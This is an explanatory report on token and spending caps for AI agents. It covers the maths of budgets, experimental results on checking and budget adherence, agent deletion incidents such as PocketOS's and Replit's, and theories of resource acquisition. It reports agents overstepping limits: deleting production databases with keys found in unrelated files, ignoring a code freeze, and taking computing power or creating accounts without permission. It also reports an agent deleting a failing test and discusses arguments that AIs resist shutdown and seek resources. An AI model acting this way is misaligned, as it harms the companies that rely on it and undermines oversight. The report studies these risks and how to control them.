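The agent could write the plan, but the costs and the list of changes should come from the company's own records, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may unintentionally misreport its progress. The manager also needs options besides approving or refusing the request. In the second run, a sensible answer would be to restore the deleted test, have an engineer find out why it failed, and then allow the agent $20 to update a few more parts before reporting back.

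All of this is useless if the manager approves requests by habit. If 50 of every 1,000 requests come from agents that have gone wrong, a manager who approves everything lets all 50 continue. Managers who caught problems as often as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts would stop two or three. At the testers' overall rate, they would stop about seven. Managers might do better because budget requests are less frequent than permission prompts, but they would also need to review more than one command per request. The company's records would show that a named person had approved every increase, which could make the agents appear much better supervised than they were.

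A proper review also takes time. If a manager's time costs $100 an hour, reading the agent's record for 15 minutes costs $25. That is reasonable before approving another $200, but not another $5. A company that sets its caps very low will get many requests that are too small to justify a review, and its managers will get used to approving them.

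## What goes wrong when budgets are tight?

A tight budget can make an agent fail at a task it could have finished, or stop partway through a change. Researchers have measured how many coding tasks agents fail under a cap, but there is much less evidence on what agents and employees cut to stay within one.

### How an agent should spend a limited budget

Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, treat a token budget as a problem of constrained optimisation. The authors, who work at Snapchat, describe an agent that chooses the way of working θ with the highest expected reward J(θ), as long as its cost C(θ) is no greater than the budget B. The standard method combines the two in one expression:

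L = J(θ) − λ(C(θ) − B), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the extra reward that one more unit of budget would bring. At the best solution, λ(C − B) = 0, so λ must be zero if money is left over, and the agent then has no reason to save. If the agent spends the whole budget, λ is normally positive, and the agent should spend only on steps that bring at least λ in reward for each unit they cost.

Suppose a test run costs $2 and has a 10 per cent chance of catching an error that would cost the company $60. The test is worth $6 on average, or $3 for each dollar spent, so an agent with money to spare should run it. But if the budget is so tight that a dollar spent elsewhere in the task brings in $5, the agent should skip the test. The company would do better to raise the cap so that the agent can afford both.

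This assumes that the error lowers the agent's reward. If the agent gets credit for finishing and nobody counts problems that surface later, the test has no value in the formula, and the agent will always skip it when the budget is tight.

Cao and colleagues' controller raises λ as spending approaches the limit B. Early in a task, the agent may explore several approaches and check its work thoroughly. Near the limit, the controller favours "brevity, directness, and immediate action". The formula doesn't require this change. If costs were known in advance, λ would stay constant and the agent would economise evenly throughout the task. A controller that gets stricter towards the end cuts back on whatever comes last, which in software work is usually testing. The paper describes the framework's design but reports no experiments.

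### Is checking the first thing to go?

Most experiments with caps count solved tasks and do not record which steps the agent dropped. The closest evidence comes from effort settings, which control how much a model reasons without capping its spending. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models at different settings. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest settings, it averaged 6.6 checking steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. On a set of larger software problems, all eight models checked more at high effort. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) similarly reports that with more effort, agents spent more of their reasoning on verifying their work and recovering from errors.

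A company that turns down the effort setting to save money will probably get less checking, but that does not always matter. Sonnet 5 failed some tasks at both effort settings, even though it checked more at the high one. GLM-5.2 passed one task at a lower setting. In one run at maximum effort, it checked more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a record it was supposed to preserve.

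Lowering an agent's effort setting may hurt the tests it writes more than its bug fixes. In *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026), medium effort gave most of the improvement in bug fixing, while high effort further improved the tests that agents wrote. A company that chose its setting by looking only at bug fixes would pick medium and get weaker tests.

Some cost-saving advice limits how much an agent checks its work. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes instructions to run validation only once for each state of the code, to check only modified files, and to assume that an edit succeeded unless an error appears. Running the same test twice on unchanged code is usually wasteful, but an agent that checks only the files it modified could miss something it broke in another file.

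There is also evidence that it can be worthwhile for an agent to check its answers under a fixed budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let web-search agents use each tool up to 100 times. Removing the step in which the agent verified its answer cut accuracy from 18.7 to 15.4 per cent on one set of questions, and by one or two percentage points on two others.

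The worry is greater for safety checks. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) points out that a strict step limit can leave too few steps for the required checks, so the agent must either skip them or fail the task. Its preliminary tests varied task length and tool reliability, so they do not show how often a tight budget has this effect. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) included scarce resources among several kinds of pressure, and found that older models chose forbidden tools more often under pressure.

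### Do models keep to a budget?

In 2024 Tingxu Han and colleagues, who developed TALE, a method for putting token budgets into prompts, found that models often exceeded tight budgets. *BudgetThinker* (2025) reports that a model without special training followed token limits poorly, and that training helped.

More recent tests show that this problem has not gone away. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives results for two Qwen3 models, which date from 2025:

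| Reasoning tokens requested | Qwen3-8B, average used | Qwen3-30B-A3B, average used |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | about 397 |
| 512 | 667 | about 481 |
| 1,024 | 735 | about 563 |

Quadrupling the budget made the models reason only 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. With the smallest budget, Qwen3-8B exceeded it on 82.5 per cent of problems. In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), models exceeded a requested length of 15 tokens in 99 per cent of 91,720 answers. The answers typically ran to about 20 tokens, where the software cut them off.

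An enforced limit holds, but it can make answers worse. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that tighter hard budgets substantially lowered accuracy, though less so for models that reason concisely. Without a limit, average token use ranged from 4,844 for Gemini-3-Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus, so a cap that one model rarely reaches can severely restrict another.

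*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a cap from the effect of telling the agent about it. In the main test, an open model, qwen3-coder-30B, worked on each of 136 short buggy programs four times under each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for roughly two repair attempts. In one condition, the prompt included an unrelated sentence of similar length as a placebo.

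| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Cap enforced, agent not told | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap enforced, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap enforced, agent told | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The cap lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, or about 109 of the 544 runs, and cut the tokens used per solved task by more than 90 per cent. Most of the saving came from stopping hopeless runs. Without the cap, 136 runs continued until they reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and those runs probably account for nearly all of the 5.5 million tokens used. A looser cap would probably have kept much of the saving and lost fewer successes.

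Telling the agent about its cap seemed to help compared with saying nothing, but giving it an unrelated sentence helped at least as much. The unrelated sentence did 2.8 points better, though this difference could be due to chance (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the cap message minus the unrelated sentence runs from −6.2 to +0.7 points).

Liu and colleagues got a very different result when they gave Gemini-3-Flash-Preview a running count of its remaining tool calls and advice on how to behave as the budget shrank. With 50 calls per task, the share of 500 software problems it solved rose from 36.8 to 55.4 per cent, at almost the same cost. The experiment had no placebo, so some of the gain may have come from the added text or the advice. But the gain of 18.6 points is much larger than the 7.2 points that Nabi and colleagues' unrelated sentence produced. An agent with 50 calls also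 has more room to change its plan when its budget is running low than an agent with two attempts.

To plan well, an agent also has to estimate how much more it will need, and models do this badly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four kinds of task. They then replayed each run step by step and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. All five models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. That figure fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

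Even though these warnings come late, stopping a run as soon as the model called the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs. It would also have cut the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Some models make the opposite mistake and give up too early. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution gets very long as the number of disks grows. In 73.4 per cent of its failures, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up on the grounds that the puzzle was too long for its token limit, although it had enough tokens left. For the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 10.7 per cent. The paper calls this "context anxiety", a term that describes what the models write and is not evidence of a feeling.

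Newer models can also conserve resources unnecessarily. According to *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), Kimi typically began compressing its working notes after using only 29 per cent of the available space, unless prompted to wait. This may be because Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs during training. Such an agent may discard details that a reviewer would want, even under a generous cap.

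### Stopping halfway

When a cap interrupts a task, the company may get nothing for what it has already spent. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention users who complain that much of their token use goes on incomplete responses. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, the software ended the run when a response exceeded the cap and did not test the repair in that response, so a correct repair may have been paid for and missed.

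Another approach is to keep the agent's partial work. Nabi and colleagues note that SWE-agent, an early coding agent, automatically submits its existing edits when it exceeds its budget. This saves some good work, but an unfinished change can look like a finished one. If an agent renames a column in a database and stops after updating seven of the twelve programs that use it, the other five will break, leaving the company worse off than if the agent had never started.

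Checkpoints limit this damage. The agent completes, tests and saves one piece of the work before it begins the next, so if it is interrupted, it loses at most the piece in progress. Suppose the whole job costs W, each checkpoint costs c, and the agent saves after every k dollars of work. If one interruption comes at a random moment, the checkpoints cost about cW/k for the full job and the average loss is k/2. The total is smallest when k = √(2cW). For a $50 job with 50-cent checkpoints, the agent should save after about every $7 of work, for an expected total of about $7, compared with an average loss of $25 without checkpoints. If interruptions are rare, the agent should save less often.

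A checkpoint cannot unsend an email or reverse a payment, so an agent whose task includes such steps also needs a reserve of money to finish safely. The software should start the next step only if the amount already spent, plus the most that step could cost and the cost of a safe finish, is no more than the cap. With a $20 cap, a $2 reserve and steps that cost up to 40 cents, new work would stop once spending passed $17.60. The remaining money could pay for undoing an incomplete change, running the tests and writing a note about the unfinished work.

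The software or a person should set the reserve, because the agent is likely to underestimate what it needs. Ye and Tan's suggested reserve of 10 to 15 per cent is a reasonable starting point. Chen and colleagues showed with their recovery pool that a reserve can greatly increase the number of completed tasks.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) tests the same idea within a single response. The software lets a small model write structured data, but blocks any token that would leave too little room for a valid ending. On one group of tasks, 54 of 61 outputs were valid, compared with 2 without this rule. A reserve can guarantee a valid ending, but not good content. As the budget shrank, the model closed lists early, then shortened the text in them, and finally left the text empty.

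### What employees do instead

Huang and colleagues report that some employees shift work to unmetered tools. Employees at companies with Microsoft 365 Enterprise can use the standard Copilot chatbot without limit and without drawing on their monthly allowance. Some draft and summarise their ideas there before they spend metered tokens on Claude or Codex. They are still using a tool the company has approved, but the spending record covers only part of their work.

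Personal accounts would be a bigger problem, because the company could neither see nor stop an agent that runs on one. Caps may push employees towards them, but this is still conjecture. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and found that 20.7 per cent paid for AI entirely themselves, while another 19.8 per cent split the cost with their employer. The survey did not link this to caps, but it does suggest that many developers already have an alternative to an employer's allowance.

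Companies have also moved employees to weaker models. The travel-technology company in Huang and colleagues' survey changed its default from Claude Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, though employees can still choose Opus. The aerospace company turned off Opus 4.8 altogether. There is no public measurement of how either change affected the quality of the work.

Cost can also affect whether people accept an agent's output. Latif and colleagues observed 14 developers at work. One accepted code despite doubts about it because the tokens were already spent, and planned to fix any bugs later. This is the sunk-cost fallacy, since the tokens were gone whether or not the developer accepted the code. But another attempt would use more tokens, and a developer near a cap may not have enough left.

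Another developer in the study described a more sensible way to economise, using Sonnet for most tasks and keeping the more expensive Opus for thorough verification. A person can also read code without using tokens, but only a quarter of the survey's respondents said they read every line before running it. Those who read more carefully reported fewer bugs in the code they accepted.

### When checking and work share a budget

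When a developer asks a coding agent to review its own changes, the review usually comes out of the same budget as the changes. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a preliminary study on 500 software problems in which checking every step of an agent's work raised the cost to 2.32 times the baseline. Checking only 4 per cent of the steps raised it to 1.29 times the baseline and worked about as well. The agent solved 76.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 76.0 per cent when every step was checked.

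If those ratios held under Uber's $1,500 cap, a developer who had every step checked could spend about $650 a month on the work itself, compared with about $1,160 with selective checking and the full $1,500 with none. So developers have a reason to skip even selective checking. There is no good evidence yet on how many developers with caps have cut back on AI review.

*VerifierBench* (2026) shows how an agent can run out of budget before it finishes testing its work. The paper tests agents that write verifiers, programs that check other agents' work. Each agent has one budget for both exploring the task and testing its verifier, and most high-effort runs in two of the categories used it up. In one example, the budget ran out before the agent had tested whether its verifier enforced a restriction on tools. The paper does not directly attribute the verifiers' later mistakes to the budget.

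*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) warns that companies that only speed up coding may just lengthen the queue for review and testing. A separate budget for checking would remove the developer's incentive to skip it. It would also pay for a review after an agent has used up its own budget, when a review is most likely to be useful.

Reliable checks can also save money. Sun and colleagues started every task at the lowest effort and moved to the highest only if a correctness check failed. This matched or beat using the highest effort throughout, at a lower cost for most of the proprietary models. The approach needs a trustworthy check to determine when to pay for a second attempt.

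### Should companies ration at all?

Mohen and Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argue in Fortune that companies should compare what a finished piece of work costs with and without AI, rather than ask how many tokens each employee should get. One of their portfolio companies was quoted $60,000 for a new website. Three employees who had never built one made it in three days with AI, using a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens. In another case, Mohen and Cohen asked an AI only to reformat a presentation about a company they wanted to buy, but it also checked the facts, found several material errors, and told them their offer was too high. They checked its reasoning and lowered their bid.

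A strict budget might well have prevented that unrequested fact-check. Nabi and colleagues' results also support the case against very tight caps. Without a cap, their agent used about 47,000 more tokens for each additional task it solved. Even if all those tokens were billed at Fable 5.2's output price, each additional repair would cost less than $2, far less than a developer's time. The token figure comes from short programs and a small model, so it may not hold for larger jobs.

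Databricks still had no spending cap for its engineers in June. SemiAnalysis, where Huang and colleagues work, has none either, although a few of its employees spend thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a day. It says its top performers are the ones who use a lot of tokens, but that does not show that the tokens improved their performance.

Everyone in this argument has a commercial interest in it. Mohen chairs Neocortex Robotics and Cohen runs AI Economics, and their examples are successes from their own businesses. SemiAnalysis sells research on AI spending. The Next Web reports that Databricks also sells a gateway that monitors and caps employees' AI spending, so it has an interest on both sides.

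Companies that cap spending can reply that much of what they cut is waste. Salesforce says its pilot team's output did not fall, and the aerospace company considers the most expensive model unnecessary for its staff. Sun and colleagues' results partly support this. On tasks that a model could solve at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Several of those researchers work for Together AI, which sells access to models and so has little to gain from telling customers to use fewer tokens.

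Mohen and Cohen's figures also weaken their case against caps in general. They estimate that a typical office worker uses about $6 of tokens a month, which is below every cap described so far. The website would have fitted within most of those caps too, since three people shared a few hundred dollars of spending. At Accenture, the three would have shared $87 of central funding and needed a project to pay for the rest. Accenture has written that in some of its environments, hundreds of requests to lift individual limits arrive each day, more than anyone could review with much care.

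## How much harm can an agent do within an ordinary budget?

An agent can do serious damage on a small budget, since a command to delete a database costs a fraction of a cent. A spending cap limits how many actions the agent can take, but it does not make any single action safer.

### The arithmetic of harm

Suppose each action costs c, so a budget of B pays for at most B/c actions. If each action has a probability p of causing harm, and the harm costs s on average, then:

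expected harm ≤ (B/c) · p · s

The cap limits only the number of actions an agent can take. At 5 cents per action, Uber's cap of $1,500 a month allows 30,000 actions. If one action in 100,000 goes wrong and does $50,000 of damage, the expected harm is $15,000 a month, ten times the cap. Halving the cap would halve the expected harm. If the damage were easy enough to undo that the same mistake cost only $500, the expected harm would fall to $150 with the same cap.

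Some harm can happen only once, since a company cannot lose the same database twice. What matters then is the chance of at least one disaster in N actions, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N if the actions are independent:

| Cap | Actions at 5 cents each | Chance of disaster if p is 1 in 100,000 | Chance of disaster if p is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 30,000 | 26% | almost 100% |
| $150 | 3,000 | 3% | 95% |
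| $15 | 300 | 0.3% | 26% |

Cutting an agent's spending cap from $1,500 to $150 reduces the risk to roughly one-tenth if the agent is reliable, but barely reduces it if the agent is error-prone.

In the formula, p is fixed, but a tight budget might raise it by leading an agent to skip checks. If halving the budget more than doubled p, expected harm would rise.

A single action can also have a large effect, because a token budget limits repetition only when the model takes part in every repeat. An agent can write a short script that sends 100,000 emails, and the script uses no tokens while it runs. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code allegedly deleted about 466 files a second, much faster than a model could request the deletions one by one.

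### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database that its customers depended on. The founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it found in an unrelated file to send one command to Railway, the company's cloud host. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

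The command would be about 150 tokens long with the key and the volume's identifier filled in. Writing it would cost about 0.4 cents at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). Rereading 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation from the cache first would add 5 cents. Uber's monthly cap would pay for about 28,000 steps like this one, and Accenture's $29 for about 540. Any cap low enough to prevent the deletion would have made the agent useless for ordinary work.

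Spending more on the model did not help either. Crane stresses that PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model, with written rules against destructive commands, but the rules did not block the deletion. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, though an explanation given after the event is weak evidence of the cause.

The damage far exceeded the cost of the step. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

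PocketOS and Railway disagree about what went wrong. Crane wrote that every Railway key gave full access and that the backups had disappeared with the data. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already create narrower keys and that Railway kept disaster backups off-site. But Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating keys did not make the right choice obvious. PocketOS had created its key to manage web addresses and did not know that the key could delete storage.

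Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's system, where deletions took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to direct commands and to backups. In the formula, the delay lowers s because someone can undo the mistake. A key that can only manage web addresses lowers p because the harmful command fails, and neither measure affects B/c.

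Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own connection for AI tools, and says its fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse a tool on the list.

Similar accidents have happened elsewhere:

- In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, as described by Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).
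- In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data, reports Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*.
- In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season weeks before its release. The producers had to cut the season again from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

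TV4 may have a point, since a person presumably gave the agent access to the production server. These stories don't show how often agents delete things they shouldn't, because runs without accidents rarely make the news.

### Why a dollar cap gets looser

A cap set in dollars allows more work as AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, has fallen about 13-fold a year. Their study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test, for example, fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents a question in under 18 months.

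If prices fall 13-fold a year, $1,500 buys after one year what $19,500 bought before. The amount an agent can buy under the cap doubles about every three months. To keep the cap equally tight, a company would have to lower it to about $115 after a year.

The price of a given level of performance falls much faster on some tests than on others, though. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the rate that differ almost eightfold between two mathematics benchmarks. Roodman and Bye also find that the price falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level.

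| Estimate | Fall in price per year | What $1,500 buys a year later, at the earlier prices |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 3.23-fold | $4,845 |
| Any level of performance, two years after a model first reached it | 4.7-fold | $7,050 |
| Games | 7- to 10-fold | $10,500 to $15,000 |
| Average of the Epoch AI study | 13-fold | $19,500 |
| Mathematics in the Epoch AI study | 16- to 19-fold | $24,000 to $28,500 |
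| MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems | 24.5-fold | $36,750 |

None of these figures measures the full cost of agent work, which also depends on retries, tools and tests. Long tasks are especially expensive because every extra hour is another chance to fail. *Agent economics* (2026), a forum post that draws on an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the example of an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time. It would complete a two-hour task about 25 per cent of the time and a four-hour task about 6 per cent of the time.

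Suppose that agent starts from scratch after each failure, and every attempt runs for the full length of the task. On average, it needs two hours of work to complete the one-hour task and 64 hours to complete the four-hour one. If its success rate on one-hour tasks rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the four-hour task would need only about six hours on average and cost 90 per cent less, even at the same token price. The cost of agent work could therefore fall faster than benchmark prices while reliability is improving, and more slowly when it is not.

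Most companies also spend their savings on a newer model rather than on more work at last year's level of performance, and the price per token of Anthropic's strong models has fallen much less than 13-fold. Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens in May 2026, and Opus 5.5 costs $20, according to Anthropic. A $1,500 cap therefore buys 75 million output tokens instead of 60 million. If the newer model is better at its work, an agent may also do more good or harm with each token.

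### Do tokens make a better unit?

Price cuts don't change how much an agent can do under a cap set in tokens. If a task needs n tokens and each costs q dollars, a budget of B dollars covers B/(q·n) tasks, while a budget of T tokens covers T/n. But n also changes, which affects both budgets.

Newer models split the same text into more tokens. In one case, Willison found that Opus 4.7 used 46 per cent more tokens than Opus 4.6 at the same price per token, so dollar caps became tighter as well as token caps. If the increase from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 is about 30 per cent, a dollar buys slightly less text with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6, despite the lower price per token.

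Newer models may also need fewer tokens to do the same job. The investor Tunguz cites a comparison in which Opus 4.5 used 76 per cent fewer tokens than the smaller Sonnet to reach the same outcome, though each token cost 67 per cent more. A company that switched to Opus would get about four times as much work under the same token cap, but only 2.5 times as much under the same dollar cap.

A model's headline price can also be a poor guide to how much an agent can do within a budget. Fable 5.2 costs more than Opus 4.6 for new input but 60 per cent less for cached input, so an agent that mostly rereads its own conversation could take more steps for the same money on Fable 5.2.

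Companies that use either unit should therefore check their caps whenever they change models, for example by running a few typical tasks and comparing the bills. This keeps the cap in line with the cost of normal work. It doesn't measure how much damage an agent could do with the same money, and that damage may have grown.

### Harm that needs a large budget

A cap is more useful against tasks that take a lot of computing, such as searching for unknown flaws in security software. Researchers do this to make systems safer, but an agent that did it without permission could cause great harm.

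Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two such projects. In the first, several agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Finding, developing and checking it took about 60 hours and $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave occasional guidance.

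The second project produced an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, though still far from practical. This project also cost about $100,000, and its agents wrote a billion tokens. Neither project's result affects software in use today.

The HAWK project cost an average of about $1,670 an hour, which would have exhausted most companies' caps quickly:

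| Cap | How long it would have paid for the HAWK project | Time needed to accumulate $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers: $200 a day | 7 minutes | 500 days |
| Salesforce, technical sales staff: $1,000 a month | 36 minutes | 100 months |
| Uber, each coding tool: $1,500 a month | 54 minutes | 67 months |
| Coinbase, highest: $5,000 a week | 3 hours | 20 weeks |

An agent under one of these caps could not have secretly completed either project in a week. But some employees have much larger allowances, and a few at SemiAnalysis spend tens of thousands of dollars a day. The thief who stole METR's key used enough credits to pay for six projects of this size.

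It is also unclear how much money such work requires. Anthropic reported the cost of two successes, and other projects may have cost as much and found nothing. The AES project also needed a researcher's help. At first the model treated the problem as hopeless, and the researcher had to tell it repeatedly to keep looking for something new.

An agent with a small budget can still achieve part of what it could with a large one. In a July note on measuring agents' abilities, METR (2026) expects agents' scores to rise with spending, but with diminishing returns. If so, halving an agent's budget lowers its score by less than half. This may not hold for a discovery like the HAWK attack, because a partial attack could be useless.

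This protection will also weaken as prices fall. If Epoch AI's average rate applied to this kind of work, a $100,000 project would cost about $7,700 after a year and would fit under Uber's monthly cap after about 20 months. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, falling below the cap would take nearly three years. Once someone publishes an attack, others can use it without paying for the search. Mythos Preview also found an attack that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer and breaks a weakened version of another cipher, LEA.

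### Matching the control to the harm

Caps work best against harm that builds up as the model keeps working. For other kinds of harm, companies need to control what an agent can reach, what it can do there, and whether someone can reverse it:

| Harm | What a spending cap does | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying a failed step all night | Stops it eventually | Software that detects repeated steps |
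| Searching for weeks for a security flaw | Stops it if the search costs more than the cap | Isolation from systems the agent has no reason to test |
| Sending 100,000 emails from a script | Almost nothing | A limit in the email system |
| Deleting a production database | Almost nothing | Narrow access keys, delayed deletion, separate backups |
| Publishing customers' data | Almost nothing | No access to the data, or no open internet connection |
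| Paying the wrong supplier | Almost nothing | Approval for payments above a set amount |

Human review also has limits. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and some work is too difficult to judge quickly. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Companies should therefore reserve human review for the few actions that are both harmful and hard to reverse.

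Delays and backups work even if nobody spots the mistake beforehand. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so the 48-hour delay would have left almost two days to cancel it.

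## Can a budget keep an agent from obtaining resources elsewhere?

A budget limits what a company gives an agent, but it does not stop the agent from using resources that are free, that someone else pays for, or that the company has already bought for another purpose. In two documented cases, agents took over computing power or created online accounts without permission, and the first sign of trouble came from network security systems, not spending records. Researchers had predicted such behaviour years earlier, because money and computing power help with almost any goal.

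### Why more resources help with almost any goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. It defines such "drives" as tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a developer could in principle prevent them, but would have to do so deliberately.

In a talk on the paper, published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro predicted that even a robot with the harmless-sounding goal of playing chess would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources unless it was designed very carefully. Money would buy it more computing power, which would let it examine more moves. A later version of the argument, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that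 a system can protect itself by spreading copies widely, so that losing one matters less. Each copy also needs a computer to run on.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguishes an agent's final goals from its instrumental goals, which it pursues only as means to the final ones. The "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that a few instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These instrumental goals include self-preservation and obtaining resources.

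Even a small, finite goal can lead an agent to seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to count them again and again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as using the resources had no downside for it and it had no better use for them. Similarly, a coding agent that has fixed a bug could always run another test.

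The reasoning fits in one line. Let V(x) be an agent's chance of reaching its goal with resources x. Obtaining a further amount y is worthwhile if:

V(x + y) − V(x) > c

The term c is the disadvantage to the agent of obtaining y, including the risk of getting caught, measured on the same scale as V. Bostrom argues that V keeps rising for most goals and that better technology lowers c. A spending cap sets x but does not change c. Permissions, network restrictions and monitoring raise c by making it harder for the agent to obtain outside resources or more likely that it will be stopped.

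### Would real agents behave this way?

Bostrom acknowledges that extra resources may not be worth obtaining if they are hard to get or an agent's rivals already control them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. We can know that an agent has a reason to obtain resources without knowing what it will do, because it may find methods that nobody expected.

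A more basic objection comes from the philosopher Gallow, who uses decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* to work out what a rational agent would choose if its desires were selected at random. Gallow finds that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its current desires and keep more options open for later, but that the odds of it choosing to acquire resources are no better than even.

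One reply is that Gallow's models include no action that resembles acquiring resources, so they cannot show whether an agent would take one. Money is also one of the best ways to keep options open, so Gallow's results may support part of Bostrom's argument.

Both arguments are about idealised agents, while companies use language models that developers have trained to finish particular tasks. An agent that has to reformat a spreadsheet will gain almost nothing from a second server. Training can also discourage theft, which is one way to counteract a drive in Omohundro's sense. But training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks may reward shortcuts that its developers fail to notice. The theory gives companies a reason to check whether agents obtain resources elsewhere, but only observation can show how often it happens.

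### Can control of resources become leverage?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) turns the same argument into a proposal for governing agents. If an agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, whoever controls those resources has leverage over what it chooses to do. The paper calls this the resource constraint thesis. For the thesis to apply, the agent must be able to recognise that it will fail without resources, but it does not have to want or fear anything.

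One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. The A-corp would own the money and computing power that its agents use. If the agents caused harm, a court could take some of those assets, leaving the agents with less to use for their own goals. The agent in charge could also give other agents narrow permissions, such as authority to make purchases of up to $100.

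Arbel and colleagues think this would also discourage an agent from secretly copying itself to another server. The copy would need computing power, and paying for it would leave less for the original. They compare a copied model without resources to DNA in a test tube. Sellers of computing power would also have reason to prefer customers backed by an A-corp, which they could sue.

A spending cap relies on a weaker version of this leverage, since a company can refuse to give an agent more money. But the leverage depends on what the agent could do without the company. Suppose an agent with x dollars' worth of computing power has a probability of x/(x + 50) of finishing its task, and that it chooses whatever makes success most likely:

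| Company's budget | Outside resources | Chance of success | Chance if the company withdraws its budget | Company's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | None | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| $50 | $100 | 75% | 67% | 8 points |
| $450 | None | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| $450 | $100 | 92% | 67% | 25 points |

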